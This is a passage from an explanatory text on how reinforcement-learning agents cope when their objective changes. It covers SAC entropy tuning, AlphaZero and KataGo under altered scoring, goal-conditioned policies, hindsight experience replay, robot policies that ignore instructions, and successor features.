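where ξ is how far the best policy has moved, λ is the weight the agent gives to entropy, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A small λ makes the agent slow to follow the change, and a large one wastes reward on unnecessary randomness. The sum is smallest when λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the weight on entropy. The agent can't observe ξ directly, so Wang and colleagues raise λ when its value predictions develop large errors.

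In a simple two-dimensional task whose goal changed abruptly, ordinary SAC took 7.8% of its total training steps to return to its earlier performance, compared with 3.7% for SAC with the adaptive weight. Averaged over 12 tasks, the figure fell from 13.96% to 7.74%, although many of the other tasks involved changes to the robots' dynamics or physics. These agents did recover, so retraining can work, but SAC rewards entropy throughout training, which helps to prevent a policy from becoming as fixed as the corridor robot's. Prediction errors can also miss changes, because they come only from experience the agent has had. The corridor robot would detect the cut in L at once, but not the rise in R until it had been there.

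Even with plenty of relevant experience, a policy can be slow to change. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) tested a simulated hopping robot whose reward depended on how closely it matched a target speed. The target changed from time to time, and the robot's observations did not include it. TD3, a model-free learning algorithm, could practise in an exact simulator that always used the current reward, but it still adapted slowly and fell over. A planner with the same simulator adapted to the new speed quickly, but moved erratically and sometimes fell too. A planner can discard its old plan at the next step, while a policy network has to change through many small updates.

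### When the old policy helps

The old policy can also be a good starting point. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent with two policies. The high-level policy directs the low-level one, which has learned to reach goals. When the overall goal changed, the low-level policy kept acting on what it had learned and only the high-level policy explored. The agent converged after about 6,816 episodes, about 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent trained from scratch.

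Meier and Mujika found a much larger benefit in a maze of 32 by 32 cells. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes, on average, to reach the far corner. They instead trained an agent on a series of 40 reward functions, each rewarding places near those the previous policy could reach.

The agent reused its old learning in three ways. It kept its value network, and it began each episode by following the old policy for a random number of steps before it explored. It also kept its policy network, but with the weights of the last layer set to zero, which made every action equally likely again without erasing the features the network had learned. Making both moves equally likely in the corridor would raise the robot's visits to R from one in 970,300 episodes to one in two. With all three measures, the agent learned every reward function in the series in each of three runs. When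 any one of them was removed, it got stuck after an average of 19 to 29 reward functions.

Following the old policy worked well here because it took the agent most of the way to the new reward. Fine-tuning can be quick then, or when two tasks share skills that the agent can retain. It can be slower than training from scratch when the old behaviour leads away from the new reward. Developers may not be able to tell from the tasks alone which case applies. Sweep-into and push-wall both involve moving an object across a table, but learning one prevented the agent from learning the other.

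### Learning the reward instead of the behaviour

A developer who has recordings of someone doing a task can train a policy to imitate the person's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the recordings to look for a reward function that would explain those actions. The inferred reward can still be useful in situations where the recorded actions are no longer useful.

Suppose a person has steered the corridor robot for a month and has always taken it to room L. A robot trained to imitate these choices learns to go left from every cell, so if the two rooms swap places, it goes left into R. A robot that has inferred that the person wants it to enter L, and can work out a route, goes right. Reward inference transfers better in this case because the objective stayed the same when the surroundings changed.

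When the person wants something new, the inferred reward and the copied policy are both out of date. The reward is easier to correct, since someone may have to change only one number, whereas the policy may need a different action in every cell. But the robot still has to turn the corrected reward into behaviour. It can do this by planning if it has an accurate model, but if it has to learn by trial and error, it faces the same exploration problems as before.

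Behaviour also leaves much about the reward undetermined. Always going left is the best policy for many possible values of the reward in room R, so a robot that finds the way to L blocked would not know whether R was worth the trip. It also couldn't be sure whether the person wanted room L or whatever is at the left-hand end, the same ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agents. Recordings from more varied conditions, such as days when L was closed, would settle some of these questions.

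Reward inference also needs an assumption about how well people's actions reflect what they want. An overtrained rat, for example, can keep pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat. An observer who assumed that the rat was acting on its current wants would wrongly infer that it valued the pellets.

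## Games in which the objective never changes

The rules of chess and Go fix the objective, so an agent trained to play either game never has to adapt to a new one. The rules also specify exactly what each move does, so a program can practise against itself in an error-free simulation. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. This took over 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, but the trained program can play any number of games without learning anything more.

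The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. Its generality is in the learning method. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and type of network for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

A single neural network provides both AlphaZero's policy and its value function. For a position s, it computes

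(p, v) = f(s)

Here p contains the policy's probability for each move, and v predicts the game's result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

AlphaZero combines this network with a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the evaluation updates the average value of every move leading there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the game's result, which improves later searches.

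The network makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games they played.

Both the rules and v encode the objective. The rules assign +1, 0 or −1 to a finished game, and a programmer could easily change those numbers. But few simulations from the early part of a game reach the end. Most stop at unfinished positions and take their score from v, which was trained on millions of games under the old scoring rule.

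A chess player who needs a win to take a tournament might consider a draw as bad as a loss. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another gives equal chances of winning and losing. AlphaZero's value, v, is 0 for both. If a draw is now worth −1, the first move is worth −1 and the second is still worth 0, but nobody can work this out from v alone. A longer search would help only if it reached the ends of games.

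The policy output also reflects the old objective, and it affects which moves the search examines. KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaZero's method, shows how strong this effect can be. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, its search follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the move's average value, P is its probability under the policy, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. For an untried move, KataGo sets V up to 0.2 below the position's average. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 0.001 because it was bad under the old objective, and the moves already tried all look equally good. Under the formula, the search would run about 35,000 simulations before trying that move once. Wu's main test games used 1,600 per turn, so the search would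 miss the move even if it were now the best one.

Search alone does not prepare a program for a new objective. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, has failed to adapt to a changed reward.

### A different number of points for White

A simple way to change the objective in Go is to change the komi, the extra points White receives because Black moves first. At the end of a game, each player scores 1 for every point on the board they occupy or surround, and White adds the komi, which is typically 7.5. Changing the komi does not affect the legal moves or what they do, but it changes who wins on some final boards. If Black is 5 points ahead on the board, White wins by 2.5 with a komi of 7.5, while Black wins by 4.5 with a komi of 0.5.

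AlphaZero's Go network receives the recent positions of the stones and the colour of the player to move. It has no input for the komi (the points White receives for moving second), so its value for a position stays the same when the komi changes. Near the end of a game, a search with the new scoring rule could still find the winner. Earlier in the game, the search would treat some winning positions as lost. This could also affect the program's style. Wu notes that strong players prefer simple moves when they are ahead and complications when they are behind, so a program with the wrong komi might take needless risks in a game it was winning.

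Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, dealt with this by having their network predict two numbers instead of one. These numbers define an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of winning for every possible komi. When a training game became one-sided, they sometimes started a branch from that position with a different komi. The method produced very strong play on a small 7 by 7 board.

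KataGo instead takes the komi as an input. Wu drew the komi for each training game at random, usually from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10, so the training data also included some extreme values. The board size ranged from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and some rules also varied. According to Wu, most earlier reproductions of AlphaZero in Go could handle only one board size and one set of rules.

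A handicap gives the weaker player extra stones at the start. This changes the starting position but not the objective, and it leads to positions that rarely arise when a program plays even games against itself. Wu therefore gave Black up to three extra moves in 5% of the training games, and usually adjusted the komi to make the game fair again.

Wu judged that all this variety probably had little effect on KataGo's strength at ordinary Go or on how fast it learned. Helped by other improvements, KataGo overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo using about a fiftieth of the computation.

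### A large win or a likely one

Most Go programs that learn from self-play maximise the chance of winning, so a win by half a point is as good as a win by 50. This can make them awkward for players who want to know how many points a mistake cost. Wu gave KataGo a utility function that also includes the margin:

U = ±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the final lead in points, x₀ is the lead that the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c is the weight on the score. The arctangent flattens for large values, so the program gains little by gambling on an enormous win. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

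Suppose that KataGo has a predicted lead of 10 points on a full-sized board. A safe move would bring a certain win by 5 points. An ambitious move has a 95% chance of winning by 30 and a 5% chance of losing by 10. The expected utilities depend on c as follows:

| Weight on score, c | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| 0.4 | 0.934 | 1.086 |

The preferred move changes when c reaches about 0.16. KataGo can switch moves without retraining because its network predicts the result and the score separately, and the search combines them each time it runs.

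KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists other things a user can change. The user can weight winning and score separately, and can count a draw as anything from a complete loss to a complete win. The user can also choose the scoring rules and the compensation for a handicap, or have KataGo play as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent.

These adjustments have limits. The network predicts outcomes as if both players will continue much as they did in training, when winning mattered more than the margin. If a user makes the score far more important, the search will use the new weight, but the network's predictions of later play will still reflect the old one. The new objective must also be something that can be calculated from the network's predictions. A programmer could write a utility for holding a particular corner, because the network predicts who will own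 each point. But it does not predict how many stones each side will capture, so a user who wanted as many captures as possible would probably need a new network.

### New kinds of chess

DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to explore nine changes to the rules of chess. For each change, they trained a new copy from scratch for a million steps (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*).

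Eight of the nine chess variants mainly change which moves are legal. One bans castling, and another lets players capture their own pieces. In reinforcement learning terms, these are changes in dynamics. Only one variant changes the scoring, by making stalemate a win instead of the usual draw. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check.

The stalemate variant shows where a search with an old value network could go wrong. In ordinary chess, a king and pawn often fail to beat a lone king because the defender can reach stalemate. If stalemate counts as a win for the side that forces it, many of these endings become wins for the side with the pawn. A search that began a few moves before the stalemate would find the win, because the new rules would score it as +1. A search that began thirty moves earlier would probably stop at positions that the old network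 values at about 0, so it might avoid a winning ending.

Tomašev and colleagues did not test how the original network would have played the variants. They trained new copies because they wanted strong play under each set of rules, so the retraining does not prove that the original would have failed. The original might have played fairly well without castling, because AlphaZero's inputs include whether each side may still castle. Its training would have included many positions in which neither side could castle, though rarely with all the pieces on their starting squares.

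The new copies also learned from scratch, so the study provides no evidence about whether a network trained on ordinary chess would have learned the variants faster or slower.

### Altered Atari games

Researchers have tested agents without retraining on Atari video games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered the memory of running games to change colours, the layout of a level or the way objects move. They trained agents on the original games with PPO, a model-free method, and then tested them on altered versions. For comparison, they also trained agents directly on the altered versions. Average scores in four of the games were:

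| Game and change | Original game | Altered game, no retraining | Altered game, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |

The Pong agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which usually moves with the ball, so they missed the ball when the opponent stood still. The altered game was no harder to learn, since agents trained on it scored slightly more than the original agents had.

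Delfosse and colleagues say in their introduction that these agents struggle when the goal changes slightly, but none of the four changes in the table altered the rewards. They did change the objective in Seaquest, a submarine game that normally rewards players for shooting enemies. A language model wrote a new reward function for rescuing divers, and PPO agents trained with it learned to rescue them. This shows that the new objective could be learned, but the experiment did not test whether an agent already trained to shoot enemies would ignore the divers.

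A larger follow-up has the same limitation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Most variations were meant to make the game easier or to change only its appearance. They also recruited more than 100 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing scored sessions of the original and one variation. People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

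Nearly all of these variations changed the games' appearance or dynamics. In Bank Heist, the variation raised the reward for robbing a bank but also added police cars that constantly chased the player, so the result does not show the effect of the reward alone. The tests did not include agents that plan with a model at run time. They might also have had trouble, because a model of ordinary Pong would wrongly predict that the opponent keeps moving.

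The Atari results are therefore good evidence that learned policies can depend on incidental details of their training, but they are much weaker evidence of how an agent responds when its objective changes.

### When the designer knows the possible objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) accepts that a fixed, known objective may suit games and puzzles, but argues that most real tasks are different. For example, a system that recommends medical treatments has to consider what patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, which it doesn't know at the start. Russell therefore wants researchers to rebuild methods such as planning and game playing without assuming a known objective. He proposes the assistance game, in which a machine is uncertain about what a person wants and learns more from the person's behaviour.

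An agent could instead maximise the average of the possible objectives. Russell accepts this when nothing more can be learned about the true objective, but not when further evidence is available. For example, if a patient might care most about living longer or most about staying active, the treatment that is best on average may suit neither preference, even though a single question could reveal which one the patient holds.

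KataGo suggests a partial reply to Russell's contrast, since a game program can serve many objectives if its designer knows beforehand how they might vary. A medical system could similarly predict survival, side effects and cost separately, then weight them to suit each patient's priorities without retraining.

This works less well when the patient cares about something the designer left out, such as being well enough to attend a wedding in June. The weights may also be hard to obtain. A Go player can enter a komi of 6.5, but few patients could say how many months of life they would give up to avoid constant nausea.

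Even in games, people sometimes want something the scoring rule leaves out. A teacher playing a beginner may want a close game that gives the pupil a chance to practise a new idea. KataGo's handicap and strength settings can help make the game closer, but KataGo does not predict what the pupil will learn.

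## Policies that take the goal as an input

KataGo can play under a new komi because its network receives the komi as an input. A delivery robot can receive its destination the same way. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state s and a goal g and gives a probability for each action, written π(a | s, g). The ordinary corridor policy has one entry per cell. If any cell or room can be the goal, the table grows to 30 entries, because the robot could be sent from each of the five cells to six other places. When the manager changes the destination from room L to c4, the robot reads different entries, so its behaviour changes at the next step without further training.

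Value functions can also take the goal as an input. Schaul and colleagues developed this idea in 2015 and called the result a universal value function. In the corridor, Q(s, a, g) is the expected return for making move a in cell s when the goal is g. A table has to learn the values for each goal separately, but a neural network can sometimes estimate them for goals it was not trained on. A robot that has practised going to c2 and c4 might also reach c3, because nearby goals usually require similar moves.

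### Learning from episodes that missed the goal

In many goal-conditioned tasks, the agent receives a reward of -1 for every move that doesn't reach the goal and 0 for the move that does. An agent that never reaches the goal gets the same reward for every move, so it can't tell good moves from bad ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got around this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). After each episode, the training program stores extra copies of the agent's moves, with the original goal replaced by a place the agent did reach and the rewards recalculated to match.

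Suppose the corridor robot starts at c3 with room R as its goal and has time for three moves. It goes left to c2, right to c3 and right to c4. The program then relabels the episode with c4 as the goal:

| Move | Reward with goal R | Reward with goal c4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left from c3 | −1 | −1 |
| Right from c2 | −1 | −1 |
| Right from c3 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose also that the robot uses Q-learning with the same starting values and step size as before. With R as the goal, both moves from c3 end up with a value of −0.5, so the robot has not learned which is better. With c4 as the goal, moving left from c3 has a value of −0.5 and moving right has a value of 0. The next time someone sends the robot from c3 to c4, it will move right, even though nobody had asked it to go to c4 before.

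Changing the goal afterwards is valid because moving right from c3 leads to c4 whatever the robot's goal was. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that the learning method must be off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this. The program also needs a rule for working out what an episode achieved. *GCHR* (2025) writes this rule as a function from states to goals, so a robot's state can include its battery charge while its goal is only a position.

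The method's performance depends on the choice of substitute goals. *ACDER* (2020) reports that the best of four strategies was to pick places the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original. The substitute goals also get harder automatically, because the agent reaches only nearby places at first and more distant ones as it improves.

The agent still has to get near the goals that matter. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the starting state. If the robot has never been beyond c4, no relabelled episode will have room R as its goal.

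### Reward weights as an input

The input can also describe a reward function, as it does in some driving policies. The corridor robot could receive the current rewards in rooms L and R as two numbers and train on many different pairs. After L's reward is cut from 4 to 1, someone would enter the new number, and a well-trained policy would turn right.

A policy can take the objective as an input without using it if the rewards in training never change which action is best. Suppose R always gives a reward of 2 and L gives between 3.1 and 5. Going left is then best from every cell in every episode, so a policy that ignores both numbers gets a perfect score, and it would keep going left after the cut.

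### Robots that disregard their instructions

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. Many test the result on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The tests repeat the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

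*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models under altered conditions. Rewriting the instructions did less harm than most other changes, such as moving the camera. To check whether this was because the models were good at language, the researchers removed the instructions altogether. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still did about as well on the Object suite, in which the robot picks up groceries.

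They also replaced the target with another object in the same scene. A robot that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, for example, now had to pick up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the models mostly carried out the original task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar failures in OpenVLA and in π0 and π0.5, two models from Physical Intelligence. When they replaced an instruction about a bottle of salad dressing with meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood. They also gave the models new tasks in familiar scenes and ran 50 episodes per task. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5 succeeded in 0.75% of these episodes.

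### When the scene gives the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a model on LIBERO with the instructions hidden and compared it with one that could read them:

| LIBERO suite | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so the image is usually enough to identify it, but in the Goal suite all ten tasks share one scene. The image-only model's 9.8% there is about what a robot would score by doing the same task every time.

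Entropy, which measured the randomness of a policy earlier, can also measure how uncertain the instruction is for someone who has seen the image. If ten instructions were equally common for the same scene, it would be ln 10, or about 2.303. The average over all images is the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v), where ℓ is the instruction and v is the image. Lian and colleagues use a standard result from information theory:

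I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the demonstrated action a once the image is known. It can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, so if the image determines the instruction, the instruction adds nothing to the prediction.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a policy can ignore the instruction and still have a training loss within H(ℓ | v) of the lowest possible, where H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of the instruction given the image. When this entropy is low, training does little to favor policies that use the instruction. They estimated it by training a classifier to predict the instruction from a single image, and got 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO's Object suite and 0.072 for their own more varied dataset of 75 instructions. Even the larger figure is low, and π0 often picked up the wrong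 object after training on that dataset.

These results explain why a policy can succeed while ignoring instructions, but they don't show that it must ignore them. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether policies follow instructions by leaving each scene unchanged but giving the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible there. They then checked which task it completed.

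In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes. In the Object suite, it did so in at most 1% and almost always completed the scene's usual task instead. A single network trained on all four suites showed the same difference, so one policy can follow instructions in one kind of scene and ignore them in another. π0.5 also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in the Goal suite. In the Object suite, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

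Xie and Alanwar then tried to cause the failure. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image for the Goal suite, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The image now identified the task, so a policy could learn to use the square and ignore the words. When the square and the instruction conflicted, however, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. They attribute this to the original network's ability to use instructions, which made the square unnecessary during training. Low conditional entropy therefore makes the shortcut possible, but whether a policy learns it also depends on what the network could do before training.

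The swapped instructions also help to interpret π0.5's 0.75% on LIBERO-Pro. In the Goal suite, π0.5 nearly always followed an instruction it had been trained on, even when that instruction was unexpected. The LIBERO-Pro tasks were new, so some of the failures there may have come from being unable to carry out an unfamiliar instruction rather than from ignoring it.

### Attempts at repair

*LangForce* proposes a training method that makes the model rely more on the instruction. One branch of the model predicts actions from the image alone, and another also uses the instruction. Training favours internal representations of the action that predict the instruction better than the image does. On a benchmark with unfamiliar scenes, the method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

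Xu and colleagues instead divide the policy in two. One part uses the image to propose physically possible movements, and the other uses the instruction to choose between them. On new tasks in LIBERO-Pro's Object suite, the success rate rose to only 10%, compared with 0% or 1% for the three other models they tested. They attribute the low rate to the small variety of instructions in the training data.

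Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, correct the policy's choices at run time. They calculate a score for each action with the instruction, s(a | o, ℓ), and without it, s(a | o, ∅), where o is what the robot observes. The difference is the instruction's contribution, which they multiply by a number γ greater than 1:

Score = s(a | o, ∅) + γ × (s(a | o, ℓ) − s(a | o, ∅))

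Suppose a red cup stands next to the gripper and the robot is told to take a blue cup further away. Without the instruction, the scores are 3 for the red cup and 1 for the blue. With it, they are 2.8 and 1.6, so the robot would still take the red cup. Setting γ to 3 triples the instruction's effect on each score. The scores become 2.4 and 2.8, and the robot takes the blue cup. If the instruction had not changed the scores, γ would have had no effect.

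Zhan and colleagues combined this correction with training on paraphrased instructions, and π0.5's average success on a set of altered and damaged instructions rose from 75.9% to 87.0%. Part of this gain came from blank instructions, where success rose from 50% to 70% even though the robot had no instruction to follow. On tasks that combined familiar objects in new ways, average success rose only from 49.7% to 53.0%.

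### More varied training

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) relied more on varied data in *π0.7*, training a model with about 5 billion parameters on good and bad demonstrations, earlier robots' attempts, and videos of people. Because the examples differ so much in quality, each comes with a description of the task and how the robot did it. The description can include the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. A user can therefore ask for a faster or more careful performance without changing the task.

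The prompt can also contain pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. During use, a separate model generates these pictures from the instruction and the current view. It predicts a desirable result but doesn't compare the results of different actions, so it does only part of what a planner does.

Some of the tests required π0.7 to go against its training data. The robots in those data had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. The data also showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back. π0.7 could move it back, but the generated pictures were critical to its success.

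On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new type of robot, π0.7 generally succeeds 60–80% of the time, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. Varied training data seems to help, since removing the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks lowered performance on new tasks substantially more than removing a random fifth. Long new tasks remain difficult. For example, π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction, but it could when a person talked it through the steps.

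### A robot policy that reasons in writing

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, reached 57.4% on the LIBERO-Pro test where π0.5 had scored 0.75%. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a general 27-billion-parameter model that can read text and images, and trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. The reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. In each round, the model receives camera images, writes out its reasoning, and gives the next gripper position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

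Tang and colleagues compared the model, trained only on LIBERO, with published results for π0.5:

| Test | π0.5 | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instructions | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 does better when the movements it learned are still correct, and much worse when they have to change. The larger model loses some accuracy in every test but usually still does what the instruction asks.

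The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. For example, π0.5 was trained to copy movements, whereas the larger model learned from whether it completed the task. But reinforcement learning on LIBERO doesn't remove the shortcut, because a model can still infer the task from most of the scenes. The coloured-square experiment suggests another explanation, that the larger model didn't need the shortcut because it could already read instructions well. Training also left its other abilities largely intact. Its average score on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision changed by only 0.15 points after further training on a second simulator.

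Size may matter as well, since the model has more than five times as many parameters as π0.7. The written reasoning clearly helps on the original LIBERO tasks, where success fell from 74.4% to 21.9% with a setting that made the model reason less before each move. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar setting, since the model had trained only at the higher one. The comparison also doesn't show how much reasoning helps with new tasks. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the model succeeded in only 1.6% of LIBERO episodes before its robot training.

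After further training on two tasks in another simulator, RoboDojo, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, compared with none for the original model. But it completed only 21 of 540 episodes on the full RoboDojo benchmark, and 15 of those were on the two tasks it had trained on. Most failures occurred because the model ran out of room for its images and reasoning. It also takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each move, even on very fast hardware.

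### Is the reasoning a form of planning?

Tang and colleagues gave their robot no separate planner and did not require it to predict and compare the outcomes of several moves. The robot could still do this in its written reasoning. For example, it might predict that lowering the gripper from the right would knock over a bottle, and so choose to approach from the left. That would be planning, with the network's own knowledge as the model and the instruction as the objective.

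The model might instead use most of its reasoning to find the bottle in the image and work out its coordinates, which the task also requires. Success rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need to check whether the reasoning contains predictions, and whether changing a prediction also changes the move. In either case, the model does a lot of computation after it receives a new instruction, so it isn't simply a policy that does nearly all its computation in training.

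Planning could also happen inside a network without written reasoning. Researchers look for evidence of this by training a probe, a small program that predicts something, such as the state of a game, from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and see whether the agent's actions change to match. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cite studies by Hou and colleagues (2023) and Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that agents trained without a model may learn to plan. They also caution that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe, or partly in both.

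### What a policy for many goals must contain

Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by studying only what an agent does. They prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently competent agent different goals and observe its actions can work out an approximate model of its environment.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also specify an action. An agent may have to achieve several of these goals in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

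The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the highest probability any policy could reach. This condition is demanding because it covers every goal up to that depth, but the proof uses only n of them, so it also works for an agent that is competent only at those.

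The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels sometimes slip, and an observer wants to know the probability that a left move from c3 reaches c2. The observer asks the robot to attempt this move ten times and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most eight times or succeeding more than eight times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them.

If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.736, so a competent robot chooses that option. The observer then raises the dividing line to nine. The chance of more than nine successes is only 0.349, so the robot should now choose "at most nine". This switch suggests that the probability is about 0.9, and the observer never has to see the robot move left from c3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same choices, because the worse option's probability is too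 low in both cases.

In general, let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth n = 51, the error bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. It is 0.236 at depth 11 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at depth 501 is 0.1, because longer goals can offset frequent failures.

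Rare events are harder to estimate. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.021, or about twice P. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals and still have little information about rare outcomes.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. Their choices still gave good estimates on average, and the error shrank with goal depth n at about the rate the theorem predicts, 1/√n.

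The theorem weakens the claim that policies struggle with new objectives because they have no model. A policy that handles enough long goals must contain the information a model would, even if its training never explicitly used one. The corridor robot's policy of always going left doesn't meet this condition. The robot would make the same moves whether its wheels slipped once in ten moves or once in a hundred, so no one could work out the slip rate from its behaviour.

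Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only one-step goals, meaning states to be reached immediately after its first action, then even optimal choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Their main theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The corridor would meet these assumptions only if the robot could leave rooms L and R after entering them.

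The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, which robots that rely on cameras usually don't. It therefore doesn't establish that π0.7 or the 27-billion-parameter robot model contains an accurate model of its surroundings.

It also does not show that an agent uses the information to plan. A policy could encode accurate transition probabilities and still have no input for specifying a new objective, such as avoiding c4 at night.

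## Successor features: values that can be recomputed for a new reward

The corridor robot's stored value of 2.624 for moving left from c5 depends on where its policy leads (room L, after five moves) and on the reward it receives there (4). When the reward in L falls to 1, only the second part is out of date. The robot can't correct the stored value, because its table contains only the product of the two parts. An agent that stores the parts separately can recompute its values as soon as it knows the new rewards.

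### Predicting where a policy leads

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. Under a given policy, the entry for a state s and a possible later state x is

M(s, x) = P(x after 1 move) + γP(x after 2 moves) + γ²P(x after 3 moves) + …

This is the expected number of future arrivals in x, with later arrivals counting for less. Most definitions also count the starting state, but this one leaves it out because the robot in the corridor gets its rewards on arrival.

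For a robot at c3 that always goes left, the entries are 1 for c2, 0.9 for c1, 0.81 for room L and 0 for everywhere else. To get the value of c3, the robot multiplies each entry by the reward for arriving there and adds the results. A reward of 4 in L gives a value of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and a reward of 1 gives 0.81.

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe successor features as a link between model-free and model-based learning. These predictions leave out the reward, as a model does, but like a value function they are correct for only one policy.

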